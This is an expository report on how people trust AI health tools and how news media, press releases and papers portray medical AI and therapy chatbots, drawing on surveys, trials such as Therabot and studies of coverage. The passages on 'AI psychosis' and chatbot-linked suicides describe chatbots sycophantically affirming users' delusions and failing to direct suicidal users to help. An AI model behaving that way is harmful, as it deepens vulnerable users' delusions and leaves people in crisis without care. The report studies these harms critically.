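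Some evidence suggests that the gap between a model and its user persists with a newer model. The revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study in which physicians worked on clinical consultations with help from GPT-5.4. Their performance improved modestly, but they still scored below leading models working alone. The physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their responses. If they had adopted every recommendation it raised, their responses would have scored higher than both what they actually wrote and the assistant's own responses. Patients lack a physician's training, so they may miss different things, but they would very likely miss some too.

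The kind of overtrust that Shekar and colleagues studied should become less common as models improve, because fewer answers will be wrong. The share of poor answers they found with GPT-3 can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot in late 2026 gives poor answers. But improved accuracy doesn't by itself teach people to recognise the remaining errors, which may be harder to notice for someone used to good answers. People could trust chatbots about the right amount on average and still be badly misled on the rare occasions when a chatbot is wrong.

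### Evidence of undertrust

Some people rate an answer lower because they know it came from an AI. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The labels had little effect overall. The main exception was that participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's. The doctor label did not raise trust in low-accuracy AI answers. The bias was stronger among the physicians, who rated AI answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness when they knew the source. Trusting an accurate answer less because of its label is a clear case of undertrust.

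The public is also uneasy about AI in the clinic. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment in their own care, while 30% were comfortable. Opinion was split on whether AI would lead to better health outcomes (37%) or worse ones (36%). Most people accepted AI for translation and scheduling, preferably with a human checking the result.

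People can be uncomfortable with an AI tool without doubting its accuracy. About half of the respondents thought AI would worsen patients' relationships with their doctors, and about half thought it would worsen the security of health information. A person could hold both views and still believe that the AI reads scans better than a radiologist. NORC's finding that a third of adults said nothing would make them more confident in AI health information is stronger evidence of distrust. If they meant it literally, their trust would stay low however much the tools improved.

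### How people can distrust AI and still rely on it

Averaging partly explains why surveys find low trust in AI health tools despite heavy use. In KFF's survey, non-users outnumber users, so their scepticism dominates any figure for the whole public. Similarly, in Gallup's survey, about a third of recent users said they trusted AI health information, and 14% had skipped a visit because of it. Everyone who skipped a visit could belong to the third who trusted the information, in which case nobody skipped one because of information they distrusted.

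Age groups show the same puzzle. In Pew's June survey, 45% of adults under 30 expected AI in healthcare to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022, but 44% of that age group used chatbots for health. Among people aged 65 and over, 42% expected AI to improve health, but only 17% used chatbots for it. Individuals who were more worried about AI, however, were less likely to use chatbots for health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI did so, though 21% of those who were more concerned still did.

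Some of these people may have different things in mind. When asked about AI "for diagnosis and treatment", many respondents probably picture a machine replacing their doctor, and they may not connect that with asking a chatbot at home to explain a blood test. The label experiment also offers some support for this, since people can object to AI as a source and still find a particular answer convincing when they read it.

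Convenience also explains much of why people use AI health tools. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said wanting quick information or support was a major reason for turning to AI, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up in private. Neither reason requires much trust. Similarly, people read online reviews they suspect are fake, and those reviews can still influence what they buy.

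Some users would otherwise get no care. Among users under 30, 38% told KFF that a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and older. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health (30% versus 14%). HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27% of recent users in the West Health and Gallup survey said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they were unable to pay.

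NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. They may have come to trust it through use, or they may want to believe in the only help they can get. Their alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or nothing, so it can be reasonable for them to act on advice they only half trust if it is better than that alternative. The Oxford trial gives some reason to doubt that it is, since people with a chatbot made no better decisions than people who used whatever they liked.

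## Does the news overstate what AI medical tools can do?

Researchers criticized health news long before ChatGPT, and their results give a baseline for stories about AI. If reporters routinely leave out the harms of new drugs, then leaving out the harms of an AI tool is probably a habit of health reporting and has little to do with AI.

### The record of health news in general

The best-known grades come from HealthNewsReview, an American project whose reviewers were trained to evaluate medical evidence. *Addressing tensions when popular media and evidence-based care collide*, by the project's founder, Schwitzer (2013), reports the results for 1,854 stories about treatments, tests, products and procedures from leading US news organisations. Two or three reviewers graded each story on ten criteria, leaving out any that did not apply. Only 30% of stories discussed costs adequately, 34% adequately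 quantified benefits and 35% adequately covered harms. The reporter seemed to grasp the quality of the evidence in 39% of stories. Reporters did much better on other criteria, with 78% of stories accurate about how new the treatment or test was and 76% clear about whether patients could get it.

The standard for benefits was fairly demanding, because a story that gave only a relative figure would probably fail. Suppose an AI tool reduces missed cancers from two in every 1,000 scans to one. The headline "AI halves missed cancers" would be true, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the tool catches one more cancer per 1,000 scans. Schwitzer also criticises stories that treat a stand-in for health as the outcome patients care about. Reporters covering AI have many chances to make that mistake, since most registered trials of AI devices measure accuracy or some other stand-in.

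These grades rest on judgement, and the reviewers did not cover every health story. *Visualizing the Interpretation of a Criteria-Driven System*, which reuses the project's data, notes that a more diverse and independent group of reviewers might have reduced bias. But a sister project in Australia, which used a similar checklist, came to similar conclusions. *Media Reporting of Health Interventions* reports that the share of Australian stories with adequate figures on benefits rose from 29% in the first half of the monitoring to 36% in the second, so most stories still lacked them.

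Oxman, Larun and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of information in news media reports*, pooled 18 studies that had graded health news. They estimate that 40% of news reports mention or adequately address potential harms, and 18% do so for costs. About half quantify effects, and 17% give them in absolute terms. Some of these estimates are very rough (the one for harms could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 61%), but they give no reason to think HealthNewsReview's graders were unusually harsh.

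A reporter can leave out the price of a scan and still describe accurately how well it works, so an omission is not always an overstatement. To detect overstatement, someone has to compare the story with the research.

*Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* (Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues, 2015) examined 130 stories published in the health section of Google News between July 2013 and January 2014. Two researchers compared each story with the abstract, methods and results of the paper behind it. They found spin in the text of 114 stories (88%) and in 45% of headlines.

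The 88% figure counts every story with at least one instance of spin, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the stories were wrong about their main point. Nearly half contained hype such as "wonder drug", which is irritating but may not mislead anyone about a particular fact. Other kinds of spin were more serious. Of 77 stories about non-randomised studies, 38 claimed that a treatment had caused a benefit, although the study design could not establish that. One story about a study in rats had the headline "big breakthrough in cure for blindness" above a picture of a human eye.

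Much of the spin was in quotes. Haneef and colleagues found it in 43% of quotes from the studies' own authors and 19% of those from other experts. A reporter can therefore quote a scientist word for word and still mislead readers. The team did not establish whether the rest of the spin came from the journalists or the papers.

The result also can't serve as an estimate for AI stories, because Haneef and colleagues studied treatments and left out research on screening and diagnosis, where much of the work on medical AI has taken place.

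### AI doctors and AI screening before ChatGPT

The study by Bunz and Braghieri covers the longest period and is the source of the newsroom account's argument about contests between doctors and machines. They searched the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Guardian* for articles on AI and medicine from January 1980 to October 2019 and found 365, more than half of them from the last five years of that period.

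The idea that a machine could outperform a doctor was in the news by 1984, when a lung specialist told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was more likely to make a mistake than Puff, a diagnostic program he had helped create. Bunz and Braghieri found that news coverage began to address AI as a person more recently. They also found more sceptical coverage, such as a *Guardian* article from January 2000 which said that AI could not deal with unpredictability and that this limited its use in medicine.

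The study does not estimate how common the "AI doctor" theme is across the press, and its findings should not be used to derive an estimate. For the years before 2015, it discusses a sample of only 11 of the 169 articles, and it states that its three newspapers do not represent English-language coverage as a whole. It is better evidence that the theme is old than that most stories use it.

Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, examined 136 media items about AI for screening and diagnosis from April 2019 to March 2020. They picked six of each day of the week at random from that year, so that one busy week would not dominate the sample, and collected every relevant item from those 42 days. Of the 136 items, 135 mentioned benefits and nine mentioned ethical, legal or social implications.

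Besides journalism, the sample included 18 press releases and nine blog posts, but these can't explain the result. Even if none of the press releases mentioned such implications, the share among the remaining items would still be under 8%.

A story about a new diagnostic tool is likely to mention what the tool is for, so the count of 135 means little by itself. The count of nine is more informative, because a reporter could have raised any of the concerns on Frost and Carter's list in a sentence, and hardly any did. Those concerns include biased data, unclear responsibility for errors and a lack of evidence that a tool benefits patients.

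The stories' wording also favoured AI. Writers often described existing screening as slow and subjective, and AI as quick and objective. This favourable description includes a doubtful factual claim, that AI is objective. Frost and Carter reject that claim because an algorithm can pick up whatever biases are in its training data.

*Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a smaller pilot study that also predates ChatGPT, found a similar tilt toward positive coverage. Of 90 mostly British newspaper articles on AI in health, 78 portrayed it as a positive and hopeful development and four portrayed it negatively. All 17 articles about clinical prediction were positive. Of the 12 about apps, chatbots and other tools for the wider population, nine were positive and two negative, but 12 articles are too few to show that reporters treated chatbots differently.

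### LLMs in the news after ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave reporters a different kind of product to write about, one they and their readers could try themselves. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the public discussion that followed, covers 21,773 English-language items about LLMs and health from December 2022 to December 2024. The items came from news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The 2,254 news items were all from American national and local outlets.

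The team used software for most of the content coding because there was too much material to read closely. They first searched for items that contained both a health word and an LLM word. GPT-4o-mini, an LLM, then removed items that were not about using LLMs for health, such as complaints about people "abusing" ChatGPT to write essays. The team measured tone with a program that scores a text's emotional language from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), with 50 as neutral. GPT-4o-mini also recorded whether each item mentioned any of four kinds of risk and whether it explained how LLMs generate text.

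People coded 100 items by hand to see how often the model was wrong. For risks, nearly three-quarters of the model's labels matched the human ones, and the model found about four-fifths of the labels that people had given (both figures are averages across categories). It did better at spotting explanations of how LLMs work. The team also ran a second model, Gemini 2.5, on 500 items, and the two models agreed moderately well, but this is limited reassurance because two models can make the same mistake. The 100 hand-coded items came from all five channels, so the check on news was small. Zhou and colleagues call the labels approximate signals, and it is wise to ignore the decimal places.

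News was roughly neutral in tone on average and was the most negative of the five channels. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive, and research press releases were also more positive than news. This is evidence against the idea that journalists supply the enthusiasm, although the team did not match press releases with the stories based on them.

News items also often mentioned risks. About 79% raised problems with the quality of information, such as invented facts or biased answers, and about 62% raised risks to individuals. These shares are far higher than any in Frost and Carter's sample, but the categories are broad. Information quality includes deepfakes, and risks to individuals include losing one's job. An article about a symptom chatbot could fall into both categories without telling readers that the chatbot might miss a heart attack. The coding also counted a passing remark in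 the last paragraph the same as a warning in the headline.

Fewer than 3% of news items explained how LLMs generate text, for example by saying that an LLM works by probability or has no real understanding of what it writes. Coding errors are unlikely to change this result much, because even if the model that coded the items had missed half of the explanations, the true share would be below 6%. Such explanations help readers judge how much to trust a chatbot. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers as a search engine does may assume that every fluent sentence comes from a source. Readers who see only that chatbots sometimes "hallucinate" learn that errors happen, but not why an invented answer can look exactly like a good one.

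Zhou and colleagues found that writers in all five channels mostly referred to LLMs as things rather than as people. This doesn't contradict Bunz and Braghieri, who were looking for a theme in particular stories. Zhou and colleagues averaged over every sentence that named an LLM, so one "AI doctor" in a headline would barely change the average.

### Studies that find caution

Two studies of AI in general challenge the view that newspapers simply pass on hype.

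In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Trained coders recorded the benefits and drawbacks each article mentioned, whether it used the language of hype or disappointment, and whom it cited. The coverage was mostly cautious and dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with speculation about the future.

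Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who developed or sold it. This supports part of the newsroom account, in which reporters depend too much on companies. But it doesn't prove that adding an independent source would make a story more cautious. A short item about a product launch is likely to be positive and to quote only the company, and a reporter who already has doubts is more likely to call a critic.

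The other study, by João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen, covers the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. Magalhães and Smit found fascination with systems like ChatGPT but also much tension and uncertainty, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The newspapers tended to present AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as undecided, and all three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

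Magalhães still faults the journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which he argues served the interests of big technology companies. He says they should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing it. This criticism is different from the charge of hype, because a newspaper could publish many warnings about AI and still give readers the impression that they have no choice about using it.

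A third study, *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Dijkstra, de Jong and Boscolo, 2024), examined news about AI in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain between September 2022 and February 2023. It found, encouragingly, that reporters in all four countries followed the same standards, such as rigour and the use of sources. But the in-depth analysis covered only ten articles per country, and it judged rigour by whether an article contained references, links or sources, not by whether the article reported its sources' findings accurately.

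### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Stories published | Material | Subject | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunz and Braghieri | 1980 to 2019 | Three British and American newspapers | AI in medicine | AI that replaces or outperforms doctors, or appears as a person |
| Frost and Carter | April 2019 to March 2020 | News, press releases, blogs and magazines | AI for screening and diagnosis | Frames, benefits, and ethical, legal and social implications |
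| University of Manchester | June 2020 to September 2023 | Three newspapers in three countries | AI in general | How journalists portray AI and its future |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three leading US newspapers | AI in general | Costs, benefits, hype and sources |
| Zhou and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2024 | US news, plus four other channels | LLMs in health | Emotional tone, risks and explanations |

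The subject probably explains a good part of the disagreement. News about AI in general covers surveillance, weapons and lost jobs, while news about medical AI is often about finding cancer sooner. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* suggests that journalists treat healthcare AI more favourably than AI as a whole. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) also lists healthcare, along with business and education, among the topics that commonly get a positive angle, but notes that studies are hard to compare consistently. A cautious article about AI in the *Washington Post* is therefore weak evidence of how the newspaper covers a new scanner.

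The subject of the coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies of AI coverage in general, most of which found it largely positive. The two studies that found cautious coverage looked at famous newspapers, which can afford reporters who know the technology. Frost and Carter took whatever their databases contained, and many people get their news from outlets more like that mix than like the *New York Times*.

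The timing of the two studies also matters. In 2019 a typical medical AI story was about an image-reading program that few readers would ever see. By 2023 millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and its invented facts had become news. Reports of deaths and psychosis linked to chatbots would also make LLM coverage more negative on average, regardless of how reporters covered diagnosis. Health reporters may have become more critical between Frost and Carter's study and Zhou and colleagues' study, but the two studies measured such different things that comparing them can't show whether this happened.

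Two studies can measure the same news story differently, so that one counts it as favourable and the other as balanced. Suppose a newspaper runs an article headlined "Chatbot spots deadly cancers that doctors miss", which praises the chatbot for 20 paragraphs and adds near the end that chatbots sometimes make things up. Frost and Carter would classify it as social progress and record a benefit. Zhou and colleagues would record that it mentions a risk to information quality, and words such as "deadly" and "miss" could pull its tone towards neutral in their data. Neither study would have checked whether the chatbot really spots those cancers.

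### Positive stories and overstated ones

A positive story can be accurate. The headline "App helps people decide when to see a doctor" would be positive, and it would reasonably summarize the results for Ada in the German self-triage trial. A count of positive stories would not distinguish it from an exaggerated headline like "AI cures blindness".

Stories that warn about AI can also overstate what it can do. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a social media user who joked about being "officially out of a job" because ChatGPT had written a knee exercise plan in seconds. The joke implies that the plan was good. Likewise, a newspaper warning that AI will replace radiologists implies that AI can do all of a radiologist's work. Coders in a content analysis would record both as risks, but either could lead readers to trust the tool too much.

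Reporters can also exaggerate a tool's failures. Their stories about the under-triage figure for ChatGPT Health claimed more than the evidence supported, though they would look like a healthy correction to hype if judged only by their tone.

Haneef and colleagues' method of checking each news story against its paper would work for AI with some changes. The types of spin they list include applying results from animals to people. The obvious equivalent for AI is presenting a score on exam questions or written cases as success with patients.

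None of the studies of AI coverage described here compares news claims with the underlying research across its whole sample. The closest is Bunz and Braghieri's comparison of a single headline, the one about a computer "brain", with its source paper. Even in that case, the article was more measured than its headline, reporting that the experiment involved 331 patients at one hospital in San Diego and that many doctors might be reluctant to trust a "black box".

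The news probably overstates what AI medical tools can do fairly often, but nobody can yet say how often, or whether it happens more with AI than with drugs. Haneef and colleagues found overstatement in most stories about treatments, and AI stories are unlikely to be free of it. Reporters on medical AI work under the same deadlines, and before ChatGPT they rarely mentioned the technology's drawbacks.

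The evidence is also dated, since none of these studies includes a story published after December 2024 and the tools have improved a great deal since then. Researchers should judge each old story by the evidence that existed when it ran. If a reporter wrote in early 2023 that chatbots could diagnose patients as well as doctors, based only on exam scores, the story was an overstatement even if the claim is true of a later model.

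## How the news covers therapy apps and chatbots

Early news stories about therapy chatbots were mostly hopeful, while many recent ones are about deaths. By November 2025, mental health concerns about chatbots were "dominating the headlines", according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025). The evidence for this shift is patchy because it comes from individual stories and one review of recent coverage, not from a count of stories in the same outlets over many years. The hopeful stories were also mostly about apps built for therapy, while the alarming ones are mostly about general chatbots that people used for company or advice.

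### Woebot and the early promise

Woebot launched in 2017 as a chatbot that taught people techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. It followed a decision tree, so it couldn't improvise as an LLM does. The Los Angeles Times covered it under the headline *Depressed but can’t see a therapist? This chatbot could help* (2017). *This Stanford research is pioneering a new way of treating depression* (Brodwin, 2017) quoted Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded the company, on its trial: "The data blew us away." Darcy also told Brodwin that Woebot was no replacement for traditional therapy.

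*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes a small, two-week trial. The researchers randomly assigned 70 students with symptoms of depression and anxiety to Woebot or to an e-book about depression. Afterwards, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, and the e-book group averaged 13.7. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. Nearly a third of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group, and the researchers did not check whether the benefit lasted. Unlike Woebot, the e-book did not teach cognitive behavioural therapy, so the trial could not show whether students benefited from the conversation or just from the material.

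Some stories also credited Woebot with reducing anxiety. Mental Floss' *Meet Woebot, the Mental Health Chatbot* repeated a claim, attributed to the company, that users had less anxiety and depression than people who read the self-help material. MacSurfer's *The Chatbot Therapist Will See You Now* reported that anxiety and depression both fell among Woebot users. Among people who finished the trial, however, anxiety fell in the e-book group as well as the Woebot group. The same article did criticise the comparison group, and it quoted an outside expert on mental health apps, who called the trial a good first step if the point was that Woebot is "better than nothing".

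That modest verdict fits the later evidence fairly well. Campbell, in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, describes an analysis of 18 trials in which therapy chatbots had small benefits, which were no longer statistically significant after three months. Mad in America reported on another trial, in which researchers compared Woebot with a journaling app, basic educational material and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. They detected no differences in improvement among the four, although a trial can miss a small difference.

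Woebot Health retired its app on June 30, 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

### The Therabot trial

Three months before Woebot closed, a team at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). The team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using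 it without prompts for another four.

Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list on all three conditions. The differences were moderate to large by conventional standards, and much bigger than in most earlier chatbot trials. But people on the waiting list also improved. Depression was measured on the same 27-point questionnaire as in the Woebot trial. Over eight weeks, average scores fell by 7.9 points among Therabot users and 4.2 points among people on the waiting list, according to National Elf Service's independent appraisal, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. More than half of the users' improvement in depression might therefore have happened without Therabot.

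A comparison with a waiting list also can't show why Therabot helped. John Torous, a psychiatrist not involved in the trial, pointed out that ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris might have had a similar effect, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* story. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own symptoms, which could have inflated the difference between the groups.

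Staff checked Therabot's messages throughout the trial, but only after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, according to the National Elf Service. The *New York Times* incorrectly reported that a human had reviewed every message before it went out. This error makes the trial sound safer than it was and hides how much of the conversation Therabot handled without prior approval.

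### What the headlines kept

Many of the problems in the coverage came from Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). It reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used the chatbot, but did not report how much people on the waiting list improved. If the two groups started at about the same level, the equivalent figure for the waiting list would be roughly 27%. The release described the trial as having 106 people, though it mentioned the control group of 104 further down. It quoted the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, comparing the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy".

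Several outlets repeated these points or went further. The Brighter Side's *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care* presented Jacobson's comparison as proof, and both it and Refractor gave the number of participants as 106. An NPR story, published as MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), opened with the claim that AI bots can deliver therapy as effectively as human clinicians, or more so. No human clinician treated anyone in the trial. Jacobson had compared Therabot's results with those of other studies, which had different patients and often different comparison groups. He had not suggested in the release that Therabot was better than a therapist.

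Other reporters covered the same material well. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) mentioned the waiting list in its first sentence. The *New York Times* gave the 51% figure, then explained why the comparison was weak and quoted Torous.

The press release also included a warning from the study's first author, Michael Heinz, that no generative AI agent was ready to operate "fully autonomously" in mental health. Reporters who used the gold-standard quote could have included his warning.

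### Readers' comments on the trial

Many people who commented on the Therabot stories were unimpressed. *Public Responses to the First Randomized Controlled Trial* analysed about 300 comments from four publications and found 213 negative reactions and 142 positive ones, so some comments must have contained both. Critics argued that technology can't fix the causes of mental illness, that therapy depends on a human relationship, and that the chatbot might not keep users' data private. Supporters mentioned cost, access and the relief of talking to something that doesn't judge.

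These commenters don't represent the public. About 85% of the comments came from the *New York Times*, whose readers are not typical Americans, and most readers of any story never comment. People with strong views are more likely to do so, and one person can post several times, a problem that *Public Perceptions of Treating Opioid Use Disorder With Deep Brain Stimulation* raises about its own analysis of news comments.

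The result was nearly the opposite among YouTube commenters. *A bridge, not a destination* used software to score the tone of 7,949 comments on ten videos about AI and mental health, and classed 58% as positive and 25% as negative. Comments were less positive under the more sceptical videos. The videos may have influenced viewers, or sceptical viewers may have chosen sceptical videos.

Even a representative sample of comments would not measure overtrust. A reader who objects that chatbots do nothing about poverty may still think Therabot works, and nobody asked the commenters what they believed before reading the story.

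### Stories of harm

Chung and colleagues give the most detailed account of the alarming coverage. They searched Google News for articles in English or French that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to a generative AI chatbot. The search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles they included appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. That suggests such stories surged, but the team screened only the first 100 results for each search, and Google may have ranked recent articles higher.

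The research team classed 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist, eight as moral panic and 16 as neutral. The evidence in the articles was thin. Of the 61 articles for which the team recorded the main type of evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on family testimony, seven on lawsuits or complaints, and only one on a police or medical document. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, which matters, but not what else was happening in the person's life. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly acknowledged another possible explanation, and more than half gave no information about the person's mental health history.

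The review's percentages are easy to misread because they count articles rather than people. Its abstract describes suicide deaths as 35 of 61 "cases", but the review covers only 36 separate cases. If 11 newspapers each ran one article about the same death, and nine hospital stays got one article each, deaths would make up 55% of the articles but 10% of the cases. Lawsuits probably widen the gap, since each new filing gives reporters a reason to write about the same death again.

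Chung and colleagues also searched only for stories about harm, using terms such as "ChatGPT suicide". Stories about people whom a chatbot had helped would not have qualified, so the results can't show what share of all coverage is negative. The team makes clear that its figures don't measure how often chatbots harm people.

Some evidence comes from outside the news. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey responses from people who reported such harm to themselves or to someone close to them. They often described delusions that the chatbot had seemed to validate. This makes it less likely that journalists invented the pattern. But respondents volunteered, and because the survey ran during the same months as much of the coverage, news stories may have shaped how they understood what had happened.

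OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or roughly 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't measure how many it made worse.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Reporters often call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with shared reality, and the cases in the news mostly involve one symptom, delusions. Some users came to believe that a chatbot was conscious, loved them or was revealing hidden truths.

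In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) take the idea of chatbot-related psychosis seriously because there is a plausible mechanism. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the chatbots learn to agree. A user offers a strange idea, the chatbot affirms and elaborates it, and the user returns with a stranger one. In one set of simulated conversations, every model tested reinforced delusions to some degree. A recognised name for the problem could help doctors ask about chatbot use and regulators count cases. But the researchers warn against a name that implies AI causes psychosis, which nobody has established, and they prefer "AI-associated psychosis".

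Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, are more sceptical. They argue that the label "AI psychosis" lumps together people whose existing illness got worse and people who may have become ill through using a chatbot. It also groups delusions by their subject, which is often a poor guide to the disorder. Someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them may have schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, and the two need different treatment. Nielsen and Osler still think long conversations with chatbots may change a person's sense of what is real, even without delusions.

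The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both accept that chatbots might do harm and that the evidence so far is weak. For news readers, the main problem is the causal claim. Chung and colleagues found that the articles' most common causal term was "alleged", but a headline about "AI psychosis" leaves out that caution. The label could also falsely reassure people. Someone with depression who has never had a delusion may decide that the warnings don't apply to them.

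### Reporting on suicide

Journalists already have guidelines for covering suicide, because sensational coverage can lead to further deaths. The World Health Organization advises them to avoid sensational headlines, undue repetition, descriptions of the method and explanations that reduce a suicide to a single cause, and to tell readers where to find help. Only 18 of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed included crisis resources. By contrast, The Star added a list of Malaysian helplines to its reprint of the hopeful Therabot story.

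Chat logs make the guidelines harder to follow. The guidelines advise against reporting the details of suicide notes, and a person's last conversation with a chatbot can be very similar to a note and may mention a method. But the log is often the best evidence of how the product behaved, which the public has a legitimate interest in knowing. A reporter can usually follow the guidelines and still inform the public by describing the failure without reproducing the exchange. For example, the reporter could write that the chatbot kept talking about the person's plans and did not direct them to a crisis line.

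The advice against blaming a suicide on a single cause also helps readers judge the technology. "Chatbot drove teenager to suicide" is a claim about the product's effect on a person. An article that also covers the person's illness, isolation or recent losses gives a fairer idea of the risk. Reporters shouldn't use those facts to excuse the company, though, since vulnerable people are among the users for whom a chatbot's safety matters most.

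### What either kind of story can tell a user

A person choosing a therapy app wants to know how likely it is to help or hurt her. Like the Florida pastor's lawsuit, a story about one death can't show how likely either outcome is, though it can establish that something terrible happened and perhaps that a safeguard failed.

A successful trial gives an average, which may not apply to her either. After four weeks, depression scores in the Therabot group had fallen by an average of 6.1 points, but individual results varied widely (the standard deviation was also 6.1). If the changes followed a bell curve, about one user in six got no better or got worse, compared with about one in three on the waiting list. Those odds are encouraging, but they come from volunteers whom staff were monitoring. Even if none of the 106 users had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still have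 been nearly 3% because the trial was so small.

Readers also couldn't get Therabot when the stories ran because, as MPR News pointed out, it was still a long way from sale. Someone who read that AI therapy works and then searched an app store would have found a different product, perhaps one that had never been tested in a trial.

Alarming stories may not correct this kind of overtrust, because most of them are about other products. Of the 71 articles in Chung and colleagues' review, 51 featured ChatGPT and ten featured Character.AI, and the team classed only one as describing a chatbot with a therapist-like persona. A reader could conclude that general chatbots are dangerous without changing her opinion of her therapy app. She might even trust it more if she sees it as the responsible alternative.

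Some coverage encourages that contrast. The MPR News story warned that some bots on the market had led people to harm themselves, then quoted a psychologist from the American Psychological Association who praised Therabot's clinical grounding. In a later *New York Times* article on chatbot safety, Jacobson called the evidence for Therabot's effectiveness "strong", according to Geisel School of Medicine's *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?*. The contrast may be fair to Therabot, but readers could easily extend the same trust to any app that features a psychologist on its website.

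A chatbot isn't safe just because it was built for therapy. The Dartmouth team's first attempt, trained on conversations from peer support groups, produced suicidal statements in the first person. The researchers caught the problem by testing the chatbot. Lazzaro's article is about Joe Braidwood, who closed Yara AI, the therapy app he co-founded, after deciding it was too dangerous. Stories like this could lower trust in apps built for therapy, including any that work. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by showing people a story about a death linked to ChatGPT and then asking how much they trust a named therapy app.

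## Where overstatement enters: papers, press releases and company announcements

Much of the overstatement in the Therabot coverage was already in Dartmouth's press release. Researchers have followed hundreds of other health claims from paper to press release to news story, and most of the exaggeration they found was already in the release. But nearly all of that work covers research from before ChatGPT, and none of it covers company announcements. Two AI claims that reached the public in 2025 and 2026, one favorable to AI and the other highly critical, did not follow that path as neatly.

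### Spin in papers on medical AI

Medical AI researchers were making strong claims on thin evidence well before the chatbot boom. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a review in the BMJ, examined 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, the researchers described the AI as at least comparable to the clinicians, so a reporter who wrote in 2019 that AI could match radiologists was often repeating an abstract accurately. Only nine of the studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the test before collecting the data, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. The median comparison group had four experts. Researchers called for further prospective studies or trials in just 31 of the 81 papers.

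Image-reading AI has improved since then, so the review doesn't show how well it performs now, but overstatement seems to have persisted. Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, presented in 2025, looked for spin in 423 medical AI papers published in 2023. In 56% of them, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on statistically significant results. In 24%, the researchers made recommendations for clinical practice without externally validating the model in the same study. Some papers presumably made no recommendations, so the share among those that did must be higher.

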